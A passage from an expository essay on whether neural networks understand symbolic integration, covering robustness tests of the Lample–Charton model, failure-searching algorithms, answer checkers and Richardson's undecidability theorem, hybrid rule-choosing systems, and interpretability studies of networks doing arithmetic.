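| Function | Top candidate wrong | All 10 wrong | All 50 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| k₁·x | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| k₁·log(k₂x) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| k₁·x⁴² | 45.5 | 6.1 | 0.0 |
| k₁·exp(k₂x) | 30.3 | 20.8 | 15.4 |
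| k₁·sin(k₂x) | 29.7 | 19.6 | 6.6 |
| k₁·cos(k₂x) | 28.2 | 20.7 | 10.6 |
| k₁·tan(k₂x) | 24.2 | 17.4 | 13.9 |

Welleck and colleagues drew 1,000 pairs of coefficients for each function. Only k₁ matters for x and x⁴², so each of those two rows covers about a hundred different problems.

The power rule covers both k₁·x and k₁·x⁴². To integrate k₁·x, the network has to halve the coefficient, and it never failed to do so. To integrate k₁·x⁴², it has to divide the coefficient by 43. It correctly integrated 26x⁴² as (26/43)·x⁴³, but its top answer for 88x⁴² was 8x⁴³, whose derivative is 344x⁴². For 53x⁴² it answered (x⁴⁴ + x)/x, which equals x⁴³ + 1 and has derivative 43x⁴².

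Hard arithmetic can't be the reason, because the answer is the coefficient written over 43, with no division to carry out. Since 43 is prime, the fraction needs simplifying only when the coefficient is 43 or 86.

The same thing happens with cosines. The integral of k₁·cos(k₂x) is (k₁/k₂)·sin(k₂x). The network got 30·cos(39x) right, although it had to reduce 30/39 to 10/13. But it wrongly gave sin(83x)/17 for 17·cos(83x) and sin(77x) for 34·cos(77x), although 17/83 and 34/77 are already in lowest terms.

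The network had no failures on logarithms, although the logarithm looks like a harder function to integrate. The integral of k₁·log(k₂x) is k₁·x·(log(k₂x) − 1), so the network only has to copy both coefficients into the right places. Welleck and colleagues conclude that the network had learned to copy coefficients into a template and to divide by 2, but had not fully learned to divide one coefficient by another.

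Ünsal and colleagues later ran the same tests on AlphaIntegrator, whose network chooses a rule and leaves the algebra to a symbolic program. Its failure rate was 0.0 percent on cosines, 0.2 percent on sines and 0.4 percent on k₁·x⁴². The comparison with the older network is uneven, because they drew coefficients from 1 to 50 and used a beam of five, while the figures they print for the older network match those Welleck and colleagues got with coefficients up to 100 and a beam of ten. Still, the drop from the older network's 20.7 percent on cosines to zero suggests that division was its main trouble there. Division doesn't explain the failures on tangents, because AlphaIntegrator's network never had to divide and still failed on 14.1 percent of them, not far below the older network's 17.4 percent.

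One-term functions with large coefficients may be rare in the training data, so Welleck and colleagues also slightly altered ordinary held-out problems that the network had solved. Multiplying the function by a whole number up to 100 made the network's top answer wrong in 16.3 percent of cases, and dividing by such a number did so in 13.7 percent. The top answer was wrong in 3.3 percent of cases after adding eˣ and 5.3 percent after adding log(x). A student who knew the constant multiple rule and the sum rule could write down each new answer from the old one.

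### Adding solved problems together

To test the sum rule, Welleck and colleagues collected problems that the network had solved and tested 1,000 sums of two, three and four of them. These are the percentages for which the top candidate was wrong:

| Terms in the sum | Powers of x | Functions with changed coefficients | Held-out problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84.9 | 29.2 | 15.0 |
| 3 | 99.5 | 61.0 | 43.6 |
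| 4 | 99.8 | 60.0 | 79.2 |

The powers had exponents up to 1,000 or the reciprocals of such numbers. The network correctly integrates x²⁰⁹ as x²¹⁰/210 and x⁷⁶⁴ as x⁷⁶⁵/765. But for x²⁰⁹ + x⁷⁶⁴ it answers x²⁰⁵/205, which is missing one term and has the wrong exponent in the other. It also integrates 14·cos(58x) and 46·cos(84x) correctly, but gives sin(59x)·cos(x) for their sum.

Extra candidates fixed few of the failures on powers, and 70.8 percent of the pairs still failed with 50 candidates. The failure rate for sums of four held-out problems fell from 79.2 to 52.5 percent. The second figure is slightly too high, because SymPy timed out unusually often in that test and Welleck and colleagues counted those cases as failures.

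People make mistakes in long sums too, but the network's failure rate rises faster than it would if each term carried a fixed risk of a careless slip. The network failed on 15 percent of sums of two held-out problems, which would mean a risk of about 8 percent per term. At that rate it would fail on about 28 percent of sums of four, but it failed on 79 percent.

Length may explain part of the difference. Welleck and colleagues used only held-out problems of 20 symbols or fewer, so that the sums would be no longer than the training problems. But a sum of four such problems also has a long answer, and most long problems in the training data came from backward generation, which pairs long problems with short answers. Length can't explain the failures on powers, since x²⁰⁹ + x⁷⁶⁴ takes only 13 symbols.

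### Longer formulas and larger numbers

Welleck and colleagues tested the effect of problem size by generating problems with the original method but raising its limit of 15 operators. The model's top candidate was wrong on 1.6 percent of problems within the old limit, 10.7 percent at 20 operators, 17.2 percent at 25, 37.1 percent at 30 and 59.2 percent at 35. Allowing ten candidates lowered the error rate at 35 operators to 49.0 percent.

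This is the least damaging of their results, because the network did not break down as soon as the formulas were larger than those in its training data. A student who knows every rule would also make more mistakes on a formula with 35 operators than on one with 15.

The failures on large integers are harder to excuse, because the rules of integration are the same for 90 as for 900. In a sample of 200,000 training sequences, 99.4 percent of the positive integers were between 1 and 100, only 0.2 percent were between 100 and 200, and 0.096 percent were between 1,000 and 2,000. When Welleck and colleagues raised the coefficients of the simple functions beyond the usual range, the network's failure rate varied widely from function to function and came close to 100 percent on the worst.

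### A program that searches for failures

Testers who choose the problems themselves find only the failures they think of. Welleck and colleagues therefore wrote a genetic algorithm, a program that improves a population of candidates by repeatedly altering them and keeping the best. Theirs, called SAGGA, looks for problems that the network gets wrong:

1. It starts from a few seed problems, such as 1, x, x + 1 and x² + x + 1.
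2. It makes about 1,000 altered versions by changing a node in the formula's tree, for example by replacing a number, swapping an operation or adding a term.
3. It runs the network on each version and scores the result. A problem that the network solves scores zero, and among the failures a shorter problem scores higher.
4. It stores the best-scoring failures, sorts them into ten groups of similar problems, and takes the best from each group as the seeds for the next round.

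The search continued until it had found 1,000 failures, which usually took three or four rounds of about four minutes each. Clustering the problems kept it from returning 1,000 variants of the same failure.

In one run the program could change only the numbers in a formula. It found that the network fails on some constants. The constant rule gives −136x as the integral of −136, but the network's top answer was

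x² − x(x + 130) + 2x

Multiplying out the bracket gives x² − x² − 130x + 2x, which simplifies to −128x. The derivative is −128, which is off by 8. For −104, the network wrote x² + 2x − (x + 25)², which simplifies to −48x − 625 and has derivative −48. It also failed on −33 but integrated −103 correctly.

Someone applying the constant rule would not write x². Welleck and colleagues suspect that the network has difficulty following the rule because its raw answers are so much longer than their simplified forms. The unnecessary terms may have come from the training data. Backward generation differentiates a random formula to make a problem, so it would produce a constant only when everything else in the derivative cancelled. If the simplifier did not shorten those formulas, the network would have learned to pair constants with long answers full of terms that cancel. Welleck and colleagues did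 not test this explanation.

Other wrong answers were nearly correct. The network integrated 2x⁴² + 21 correctly, but its answer for 2x⁴² + 22 simplifies to 2x⁴³/43 + 938x/43, where the last term should be 22x (946x/43). It also integrated 30ˣ correctly as 30ˣ/log(30), but for 119ˣ it gave 119ˣ⁻¹, which divides 119ˣ by 119 instead of log(119).

SAGGA searches for failures, so it can show that they exist but not how common they are. Some of the failures it records also shouldn't count against the network. For example, it started from −x² + x + log(4)·tan(x), which the network solves, and recorded a failure on −x² + x + log(4)·tan(17x²). But tan(17x²) has no elementary antiderivative, so no network could have answered correctly. Welleck and colleagues acknowledge this problem for a separate group of failures, such as 169·sin(4x)/x, whose integral needs a special function. The tests with changed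 coefficients and sums avoid this problem because every integral in them has an elementary answer.

### How the errors compare with a student's

Since the network integrates −103 and fails on −104, it hasn't learned the general rule for integrating constants. A pupil who misapplies a rule usually does so consistently, as Skemp's boy did with his decimal points, but no obvious mistaken rule would turn −104 into −48x − 625 and −136 into −128x.

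The failure rates alone wouldn't settle whether the network understands the mathematics, because people are unreliable too. In the experiments that the 2026 essay on symbols relied on, adults systematically applied what they had just been taught only 70 to 90 percent of the time. The network's top answer was right on 70 to 76 percent of the exponentials, sines, cosines and tangents, at the low end of that range.

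The network tends to fail on unusual problems, whereas we expect a student to do worse as the mathematics gets harder. A version of the network integrated a quotient with an eighth-degree polynomial under a square root, but the released version could not integrate −136. In tests by Moreno Arcas, the released network did better on integrals that require substitution or integration by parts than on an easier set with many large coefficients.

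The link between failures and rarity is an inference from the general distribution of numbers and lengths, because Welleck and colleagues did not count how often each type of problem appears in the training data. Rarity also can't fully explain the pattern, because 88·log(77x) is presumably about as rare as 88·cos(77x), and the network never failed on the logarithms. The network seems to have learned something close to a general procedure for answers that require only copying, and something much less exact for answers that require a calculation.

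Davis's comparison fits much of this. The answers 8x⁴³, sin(77x) and 119ˣ⁻¹ all look like the right integral with the wrong constant, as we'd expect from a student who has a feeling for what integrals look like. But Davis's student has learned none of the rules, and the network made no errors on two of the seven functions.

Barket and colleagues take the study as showing that networks trained in this way lack the structured reasoning that symbolic mathematics requires. Welleck and colleagues trace most of the failures to the network's probabilities rather than to beam search. They speculate that the space of formulas is so large that even tens of millions of examples contain few problems of any one type, that many different rules fit those few, and that the training procedure doesn't necessarily favor the simplest. This explanation concerns learning more than understanding. It is Kripke's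 puzzle about "plus" and "quus" as a practical difficulty, since the network's examples with small numbers did not determine what it would do with −104. Researchers have since run similar tests on general language models.

### Unfamiliar to which network?

Networks trained for other mathematical tasks fail in similar ways. In symbolic regression, a program receives points on a curve and has to find the formula that produced them. In *Analyzing Generalization in Pre-Trained Symbolic Regression* (2025), Voigt, Kahlmeyer and colleagues studied transformers trained for this task on large collections of random formulas generated by Lample and Charton's method.

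In one of their tests, they gave four networks points from the parabola y = x² and shifted or stretched the range of x-values. The networks mostly recovered the formula only when the x-values lay in or very near their training range. One network tolerated some stretching, but none tolerated much of a shift. On a standard collection of 144 formulas, the best pure transformer recovered 31 percent from points inside its training range and 4 percent from points outside it. PySR, a program that has no training data and searches for each formula from scratch, fell from 45 to 40 percent.

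Which problems are unfamiliar depends heavily on the network, as Moreno Arcas's own system, Func-JEPA, shows. Func-JEPA represents each function as a list of 256 numbers, so that functions with similar values and slopes between −π and π have similar lists. A second network predicts the list for the antiderivative, and a decoder turns this list into candidate formulas. The system then adjusts and combines the candidates and accepts an answer only if SymPy confirms that its derivative is the original function. It trained on 2 million functions from 17 families, such as polynomials, sums of sines and bell curves. Formulas built at random made up only 4.2 percent of these functions and had at most five operators.

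To test Func-JEPA outside its training distribution, Moreno Arcas differentiated random formulas with six to eight operators and asked for the originals back. He also ran the 2019 network on these problems and on several other collections. The table shows the percentage of integrals that each solved:

| Problems | Func-JEPA | Lample–Charton model | SymPy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Func-JEPA's own test functions | 91.7 | 68.7 | 99.3 |
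| Integrals that need substitution or parts | 66.7 | 90.0 | 100 |
| Derivatives of random formulas, 6 to 8 operators | 44.3 | 99.3 | 71.8 |
| Lample and Charton's backward problems | 24.0 | 98.5 | not reported |

Func-JEPA solved 44.3 percent of the integrals of unfamiliar size, while the 2019 network solved 99.3 percent of them. The integrals were new to Func-JEPA in size and mostly in kind, but they were familiar to the 2019 network because Moreno Arcas generated them the same way Lample and Charton generated their backward problems. Their six to eight operators are also well within the 2019 network's limit of 15. On Func-JEPA's own test functions, Func-JEPA did better than the 2019 network. So whether a problem is out of distribution depends on the training set as well as the problem, and neither 99.3 percent nor 68.7 percent measures how well the 2019 network integrates in general.

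Func-JEPA's errors also resemble those of the older network. When its decoder fails, the formula usually has the right structure but a wrong constant, such as 189 instead of 171. Its rejected answers are often good approximations. On its own test functions, its formulas gave the area under the curve between −π and π to within 1 percent in 99.3 percent of cases, including cases where SymPy could not confirm the formula. That might be accurate enough for engineering, but an approximate antiderivative doesn't show that the system has the rule that produces the exact one.

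### Whether more varied training would teach the rule

If the network fails on some problems because they are rare in its training data, one remedy is to add more of them. When Lample and Charton added forward problems to the training data, the network's failures on forward problems largely disappeared. It is unclear whether a larger and more varied training set teaches the network the rule or only widens the range of problems it can solve.

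In symbolic regression, the evidence mostly favors the second answer. Voigt and colleagues trained their own transformer on between 1 million and 16 million distinct formulas and tested it on 119 formulas from Richard Feynman's physics lectures. The share it recovered rose from 34 to 50 percent as the training set grew. But about half of the Feynman formulas were in the training data, and these made up 82.6 percent of those the network recovered. The other 17.4 percent of recovered formulas were new to it, so it was doing more than recall.

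Rescaling the points improved the network's results on unfamiliar ranges more than adding data did. When the researchers rescaled every set of points to a common scale, the network recovered 23 percent of the 144 standard formulas whether or not the points came from its training range. Without rescaling, it recovered 35 percent inside the range and 9 percent outside. Even with rescaling, it tended to miss formulas with sines and cosines when the points came from outside the range. The researchers conclude that larger training sets are unlikely to solve the problem by themselves.

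A second study from the same university, *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026), distinguishes variety in the structure of training programs from variety in what they compute. Voigt, Habeck and Giesen listed millions of small programs that compute a number from x with arithmetic, roots, exponentials, logarithms, sines and cosines. A transformer saw 1,000 inputs and outputs of a program and had to write the program. When the training programs varied in both ways, success on unfamiliar mixtures rose from about 10 to about 19 percent. They then held back from training the fifth of the programs whose structure was furthest from the typical one, and performance dropped by more than 30 percent on programs of those kinds. Each doubling of computing power brought about the same modest gain.

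Charton has reported a more hopeful result. Yehuda and colleagues argue that a network trained on synthetic problems can be no better than the problems its generator can supply. Charton thinks his matrix experiments may be a counterexample, because his networks handled collections of matrices that were very rare in their training data. If networks can generalize that far, one trained only on solvable cases might also solve hard ones. But those matrices were rare in the training data, not absent from it, so the experiments don't show that a network can solve kinds of problems it never saw in training.

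The clearest evidence that a transformer can learn a case of a rule without being shown that case comes from a much smaller experiment. In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, Gray (2026) trained small transformers to predict a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that changes step by step. A cell's next value is 1 if an odd number of 1s appear among it and its two neighbors, and 0 otherwise. Gray withheld one of the eight possible three-cell patterns by never grading the networks on what follows it.

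If the withheld pattern is 101, for example, it leads to 0 because it has two 1s, but the three patterns that differ from it in one place (001, 111 and 100) all lead to 1. Any method that copies the answer of the nearest examples must therefore fail, and Gray proves this for several standard methods. The transformer found the right value in 8 of 80 runs with short training, and in 47 of 60 with longer training on patterns that it had at first failed to learn. Gray examined two of the successful networks and found that they computed the rule exactly.

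The network could learn the missing case because it had to predict four steps in a row, and a wrong value after 101 caused errors in later values that Gray did grade. On a related rule with a wider neighborhood, all ten runs succeeded when the network predicted several steps, and none succeeded when it predicted only one. Gray accepts that transformers fail to extend what they learn to longer sequences and that they often rely on pattern matching. The experiment rules out only the claim that they can never do anything other than pattern matching.

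In the Lample–Charton model's training, no later prediction depended on whether an answer had the right derivative, so the training procedure could not use the fact that an antiderivative must differentiate back to the original function. Gray's result suggests that this kind of feedback could matter more than millions of further examples, but none of these studies has tested it on integrals.

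## The model's guesses and the program that checks them

The network's training does not use the rule that an antiderivative must differentiate back to the original function. SymPy applies that rule afterwards to test the network's answers. The system that beat Mathematica therefore combines a network that proposes formulas with a program that checks them.

If a generator of random formulas replaced the network, the system would still accept almost no wrong answers, but it would hardly ever find a right one. Without SymPy, the network would still write the right integral for most problems like those it trained on, but nothing would distinguish these answers from its mistakes.

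The checking step uses the definition of an antiderivative, F′ = f, only because Lample and Charton built it in. If understanding integration includes knowing what counts as an integral, the network deserves no credit for that part. SymPy deserves little either, because checking an answer requires only the rules of differentiation and a good simplifier, not integration.

The network and the checker together fail the same tests as the network alone. Even with 50 candidate answers and a checker to pick out the right one, the pair could not integrate most sums of two powers whose terms it could integrate separately. This is a reason not to credit the pair with understanding in the way Searle's opponents credit the man together with his rules.

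### What a score with 50 candidates measures

Allowing 50 candidates instead of one nearly doubled the score on second-order differential equations. The higher score is fair for the whole system, because a user with a new equation could also check the candidates by substituting them into it, without knowing the solution in advance. But it is little evidence of whether the network can tell a right answer from a wrong one, since SymPy picks out the correct answers.

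With enough guesses, a system can solve problems without any skill at guessing. Desmond turned his lists of formulas and their derivatives into an integration program that contains no neural network. When someone enters a function, the program looks for it among the derivatives. It finds x²/cos(x) as the integral of

x·sec(x)·(2 + x·tan(x))

where sec(x) is 1/cos(x). RUBI needs 13 steps for this integral. Desmond's program also solved two of the problems in RUBI's own test suite that RUBI can't solve. One of them has the answer −x^(−1/x).

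Nobody would say that a list of formulas understands integration, and such a list solves few problems. Two lists with about 370,000 formulas between them contained the answers to only 184 of the 72,401 problems in RUBI's test suite, or about 0.25 percent. The Lample–Charton model solved 28 percent of a sample of 200 RUBI problems with ten guesses each, and its skill lies in needing so few guesses. The sample left out problems the network could not process, so the two results aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is large.

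### Whether the search or the network is at fault

When beam search returns only wrong answers, the cause may be a search error or a model error. In what Welleck and colleagues call a search error, the search drops the beginning of the right answer too early, even though the network would have given the complete answer a high probability. In a model error, the network gives a wrong answer a higher probability than the right one, and a better search would only find the wrong answer more reliably.

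They looked for the cause by widening the beam search to 500 candidates on functions of the form k₁·exp(k₂x). On the problems where all 500 candidates were wrong, the network gave its top answer an average probability of 0.94, and the 500 candidates together accounted for more than 99 percent of the probability. These errors clearly came from the model rather than the search. They also drew 500 answers at random according to the network's probabilities and got only 14 different ones.

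The average probability of the network's top answer was almost the same, 0.92, on the problems where at least one of the 500 candidates was right. Some of those top answers were wrong, so this isn't a clean comparison of right and wrong answers. Still, a user could not have spotted the problems with no correct candidate by looking for low confidence.

On ordinary forward problems, Welleck and colleagues compared the probability the network gave the stored solution with the probabilities it gave its own wrong candidates. When the network produced one candidate and failed, the stored solution was less probable than the wrong answer in 91.6 percent of cases. When it produced ten and all were wrong, the stored solution was less probable than even the tenth in 65.2 percent of cases. Welleck and colleagues conclude that a perfect search would not fix these failures.

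The two percentages may be too high, because the network may have given a higher probability to a correct answer written differently from the stored solution. But the network fails only 4.4 percent of forward problems with ten candidates, so if a perfect search fixed the remaining 34.8 percent of those failures, the score would rise by about 1.5 points.

A longer list of candidates can hide the model's errors. On the exponentials, the failure rate fell from about 30 percent with one candidate to about 3 percent with 500, and on cosines it fell to 0.1 percent. But the network often ranked the right answers near the bottom of the list and gave them probabilities of a few in a million. Its wrong answers to such problems usually have the right form and the wrong coefficient, so a long list may reach the right coefficient by running through many others. For sums of powers, the lists that Welleck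 and colleagues tried were far too short, and with 50 candidates the system still failed on 91.3 percent of sums of three powers.

Checking also takes time. Welleck and colleagues timed SymPy on 3,000 sums of powers, allowing up to one second per check and stopping at the first candidate that passed. Checking one candidate per problem took about 5 minutes, and checking up to 50 took 2 hours and 15 minutes. Checking all 50 candidates for every problem, at one second each, would have taken almost 42 hours.

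### What the checker cannot decide

SymPy can also misjudge whether an answer is right, and no improvement to the program could remove this weakness completely. The result by Daniel Richardson that Davis cites appeared in *Some undecidable problems involving elementary functions of a real variable* (1968). It covers formulas built from x, rational numbers, π and log 2 using addition, multiplication, sines, exponentials and absolute values. Richardson proved that no program can decide, for every such formula, whether it equals zero for all x.

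The proof first shows that no program can always tell whether a formula g ever takes a negative value. Since sin(πx) is zero exactly when x is a whole number, formulas with sines can encode questions about whether an equation has whole-number solutions. Mathematicians had already shown that no program can answer every such question about equations with variable exponents. The expression |g| − g is zero everywhere exactly when g is never negative, so a program that could always recognize zero could also tell whether g is ever negative. Therefore no program can always recognize zero.

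The Lample–Charton model's symbols can express every constant and function in Richardson's theorem, because π is 4·arctan(1) and |g| is √(g·g). Checking an integral also includes his problem as a special case. The derivative of a constant is zero, so to check whether 5 is an antiderivative of f, the checker has to decide whether f is zero everywhere.

A checker of this kind will mostly err by rejecting right answers or running out of time. If SymPy reduces the difference between two expressions to zero, they are equal, barring a bug, but if it doesn't, they may still be equal by an identity that SymPy missed. Welleck and colleagues consider an answer wrong for practical purposes if nobody can feasibly verify it.

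Numerical checks avoid much of the difficulty. Desmond evaluates each formula to 50 digits at 60 random points between 0.2 and 5, rounds the results to ten significant figures, and treats two formulas as equal if all 60 values match. He estimates the chance that two different functions would pass at less than 1 in 10⁶⁰⁰. A match isn't a proof, and the test covers only that range. For example, √(x²) and x would match at every point, although they differ when x is negative. But for most purposes the evidence is overwhelming, so a checker can be very good even though Richardson's theorem rules out a perfect one.

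### People also guess and check

A defender of the network can reply that people guess and check too. A student who suspects a substitution will work tries it and differentiates the result. Conventional computer algebra systems do something similar. According to Desmond, Mathematica, Maple and SymPy often begin with a version of the Risch–Norman method, in which they guess the form of the answer with unknown coefficients. For x·eˣ, the guess might be (ax + b)·eˣ, whose derivative is (ax + a + b)·eˣ. This equals x·eˣ if a = 1 and a + b = 0, so b = −1 and the answer is (x − 1)·eˣ.

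Differentiating a guessed integral shows whether it is right, and can also show how to correct a wrong coefficient. The Lample–Charton system uses its checker only to accept or reject a guess. When the network proposes 8x⁴³ as the integral of 88x⁴², SymPy rejects it and the system tries the next candidate. A student who differentiated 8x⁴³ and got 344x⁴² would see that only the coefficient was wrong, and multiply her answer by 88/344 to get (88/43)·x⁴³. The same method would correct sin(77x) as the integral of 34·cos(77x). Many of the network's failures on simple functions could therefore have been corrected by multiplying by a constant, but the system has no step that does this.

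The reply is right that guessing is compatible with understanding, but it leaves out how people use the check. Knowing when an answer is wrong and what is wrong with it is a large part of what we expect from someone who understands integration. The network shows no sign of this, since it gave wrong answers to the exponentials with about 94 percent confidence.

The objection applies to how Lample and Charton built their system, and other designs avoid at least part of it. Lample and Charton cite earlier work in which Arabshahi and colleagues trained networks to predict whether a formula solves a given differential equation. *LADDER* (2025) uses the check during training. It starts with a general language model and a set of hard integrals, generates a tree of progressively simpler variants of each integral, and trains the model on them by reinforcement learning. A program checks each answer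 by numerical integration, and the model is rewarded for answers that pass. This kind of check can estimate the area under f between a and b and compare it with F(b) − F(a), so it needs no simplifier. The requirement that F′ = f therefore shapes the network's weights, although the model still doesn't carry out the check itself.

### Letting the program do the calculus

Barket and colleagues give the network less to do. Their networks choose among Maple's integration methods in two stages, first predicting which methods will succeed and then ranking them by how compact their answers will be. A bad choice may waste time or produce a needlessly long answer, but the answer will be correct unless Maple itself is wrong. For the integral of r²·cos²(x) + r²·sin²(x), Maple's usual order of methods gives a sum of two bracketed expressions with sines and cosines that cancel, while the network's choice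 gives r²x. Davis's example of an integral that needs simplifying first relies on the same identity, sin²(x) + cos²(x) = 1.

The best of these networks chose the best method for almost 90 percent of the held-out problems and 73 percent of those in Maple's own test suite. On the test suite, its choice gave an answer within 10 percent of the shortest possible length 80 percent of the time, 17.3 percentage points more often than Maple's selection did. The placeholders that Barket and colleagues used to guard against near copies replace most of the numbers in a problem, so 17·cos(83x) and 34·cos(77x) become identical inputs. A network can work without those numbers if it only picks a method, but it would need them to write the integral.

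In AlphaIntegrator, Ünsal and colleagues have the network choose a rule at every step, and the program applies it. For example, the network can propose the substitution y = log(x) for the integral of x·(4x + log(x) − 2), and the program turns it into the integral of (y + 4e^y − 2)·e^(2y). To integrate −136, the network only has to choose the constant rule, and the program writes −136x. If a rule doesn't apply, the program leaves the formula unchanged.

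Because the program makes only valid changes, the final answer needs no separate check, and nobody has to decide whether two complicated formulas are equal. This avoids the problem posed by Richardson's theorem, but it limits the system to the rules that its designers supplied.

The network chooses which rule to try, the part of integration that people call an art. SymPy's step-by-step integrator, for instance, has a routine for integration by parts but never tries it on x·cosh(x), where cosh is the hyperbolic cosine. On held-out problems, the network's five proposals almost always included the recorded next step. The network can't carry out the rules itself, and it may have learned nothing about why they hold.

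It can be hard to tell how much of such a system's success comes from its network. Func-JEPA is a useful example because Moreno Arcas, who built it, measured its performance as he added parts. Its network's predictions are too imprecise to identify a function, with a typical error of about 7 percent in the related task of predicting derivatives. When the system only turned these predictions into formulas, adjusted the constants and checked the results, it solved 16.7 percent of the 30 integrals that require substitution or integration by parts. Combining and splitting formulas raised this to 20 percent, a procedure for integration by parts raised it to 43.3 percent, and symbolic substitution and trigonometric rewriting raised it to 66.7 percent. The network stayed the same throughout, so three quarters of the final score came from the procedures he added.

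In *Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Equation Solving*, O'Keeffe (2026) trained a network to solve equations one step at a time. The network learned from rewards alone, without worked solutions, and a problem counted as solved when substituting the answer into the equation confirmed it. Unlike AlphaIntegrator's network, it therefore did not learn its steps from a program that could already solve the problems. On four families of equations that need a change of variable, it solved 67 percent with a single attempt and 79 percent with beam search, while the best search method without learning solved 64 percent. But a separate generator, trained on examples, supplied the change of variable. Replacing that generator with a call to a computer algebra system changed the success rate by at most two percentage points.

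## What has been found inside networks that do mathematics

No published study seems to have traced how a network computes an antiderivative. Researchers have tested the Lample–Charton model by examining its answers and the probabilities it assigns to them, but many different processes can produce right answers, as Block's table shows. Most of the evidence about internal computation comes from networks trained on simpler mathematics.

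For integrals, the closest anyone has come is a set of attention maps, which show how strongly a network draws on each part of the problem as it writes each symbol of the answer. Kubota and colleagues drew these maps for their LSTM on two problems whose answers are cos³(x)/x and cos⁴(x)/x. Both are cases of one formula:

∫ −cosⁿ⁻¹(x)·(cos(x) + n·x·sin(x))/x² dx = cosⁿ(x)/x + C

The two maps were very similar except at the constants 3 and 4. Kubota and colleagues took this as a sign that the network integrates by the formula and focuses on n. But n also appears in the problem, as a factor, so a network that had stored the form of the answer could copy n into it and would probably produce the same maps. The training set may well have contained other powers of the cosine divided by x, since Kubota and colleagues built their functions by systematically multiplying elementary ones.

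Attention maps are weak evidence of how a network works. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) classes them as correlational evidence that needs to be confirmed by experiment. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, studied transformers that process sequences of balanced brackets and found that a whole layer's attention pattern can be nearly random while the network still works.

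Researchers therefore also use other techniques. A probe is a small separate model trained to predict some quantity from the network's intermediate values. Its success shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Attribution estimates how much each input symbol or part of the network contributed to an output. Intervention changes or deletes part of the computation to see whether the answer changes, and it gives the best evidence that the part matters.

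### Finding the greatest common divisor without Euclid

Researchers can sometimes infer a network's rule without examining its internals, because the mathematics allows few possible rules. In *Learning the greatest common divisor*, Charton (2023) trained small transformers on pairs of integers up to a million and sorted their predictions by the true answer.

Euclid's algorithm, the textbook method, finds the greatest common divisor of 105 and 150 by dividing repeatedly and keeping the remainders. Dividing 150 by 105 leaves 45, dividing 105 by 45 leaves 15, and dividing 45 by 15 leaves nothing, so the answer is 15. Charton's network for numbers in base 10 gives 5. It has in effect a list of divisors, made by multiplying 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 by 1, 5 or 25, and it outputs the largest one that divides both numbers. The list contains no multiples of 3, because you can't tell whether a number is divisible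 by 3 from its last digits in base 10.

The same rule accounts for the networks' very different scores in different bases:

| Base | Correct divisors, out of 1 to 100 | Accuracy on random pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 997 | 1 | 61.3 |
| 10 | 13 | 84.7 |
| 30 | 27 | 94.7 |
| 420 | 38 | 96.8 |

About 61 percent of random pairs of integers have no common factor greater than 1, so a network can score 61 percent by always answering 1, which is essentially what the base-997 network did.

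A network gave the same answer for almost all pairs of numbers with the same greatest common divisor. Charton calls this a significant achievement and writes that the model can tell whether two pairs share a greatest common divisor. That seems too generous. A number divides both members of a pair exactly when it divides their greatest common divisor, so any solver that checks a list of divisors will be consistent in this way. The base-10 network also gives the same answer, 5, whether the true answer is 5, 15 or 35.

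The lists grew with longer training. One base-1000 network made no visible progress for about 100 epochs of 300,000 examples each. It then learned to recognize 3, and its accuracy on that divisor rose from 0.2 to 93 percent within five epochs. It learned multiples of 3 next. Charton describes the method as a sieve, in which each new prime splits the existing groups of pairs into multiples and non-multiples, and he notes that it is unrelated to Euclid's algorithm. When he included more small numbers and more large divisors in the training data, the best networks got 91 of the first 100 divisors right, missing only the primes from 59 to 97.

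Part of the rule came from how common each answer was in the training data. When Charton made all divisors from 1 to 100 equally common, a base-10 network still grouped the pairs as before, but its answer for a group changed from one epoch to the next. For pairs with greatest common divisors of 1, 3, 7 or 9, it answered 1 at epoch 266, mostly 19 at epoch 267 and 73 at epoch 268, and its overall accuracy fell from 81 to 4 percent. In the original training, the network had answered 1 for this group because 1 was the most common correct answer in the group.

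### Right arithmetic, wrong number of steps

Charton and Narayanan (2025), in *Transformers know more than they can tell*, applied the same approach to a harder calculation. The Collatz sequence replaces an odd number n with (3n + 1)/2 and an even number n with n/2. They trained transformers to take an odd number and predict the odd number reached after all the consecutive upward steps and then all the halvings. From 7, the upward steps lead to 11, 17 and 26, and one halving gives 13.

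"Transformers know more than they can tell: Learning the Collatz sequence" describes networks trained to predict distant terms of the Collatz sequence, which replaces an even number n with n/2 and an odd number n with (3n+1)/2. The study trained 56 networks on about 300 million examples each, with numbers written in a different base, from 2 to 57, for each network. The best reached 99.7 percent accuracy and the worst 25 percent. All of them learned the problem in the same order, in groups defined by the number of upward steps and halvings. At any point in training, a network solved nearly every problem in a group or almost none.

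The errors were just as regular. The base-27 network could handle one upward step followed by up to three halvings. When a problem had one upward step and more than three halvings, the network nearly always gave the number reached after the third. From 53, for example, the sequence goes up to 80 and then down through 40, 20 and 10 to 5, so this pattern gives 10, even though the correct answer to such a problem is always odd. The network got 71.4 percent of problems right, and another 21.6 percent of its answers were off only by a factor that was a power of two.

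Charton and Narayanan conclude that the networks learn deep properties of the problem instead of relying on shortcuts. When the networks erred, their arithmetic was right and the number of steps was wrong. But once the number of steps of each kind is fixed, the calculation reduces to one short formula, such as (3n + 1)/4 for one upward step and one halving. A network could store a formula for each combination of step counts and never carry out a loop. We can't determine from the answers alone whether it does.

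Nobody has sorted the integration network's errors as thoroughly. Some, such as its answer for the constant −104, follow no obvious rule, but sorting them all might reveal more patterns.

### Adding by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out the whole algorithm a network used for addition modulo 113, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 113. For example, 55 + 71 = 126, which leaves 13. The network was a one-layer transformer, which they trained on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested on the rest.

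The network places the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock, and represents each one by the sine and cosine of its angle. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles, and the network does this with the standard identities, such as

cos(u + v) = cos(u)·cos(v) − sin(u)·sin(v)

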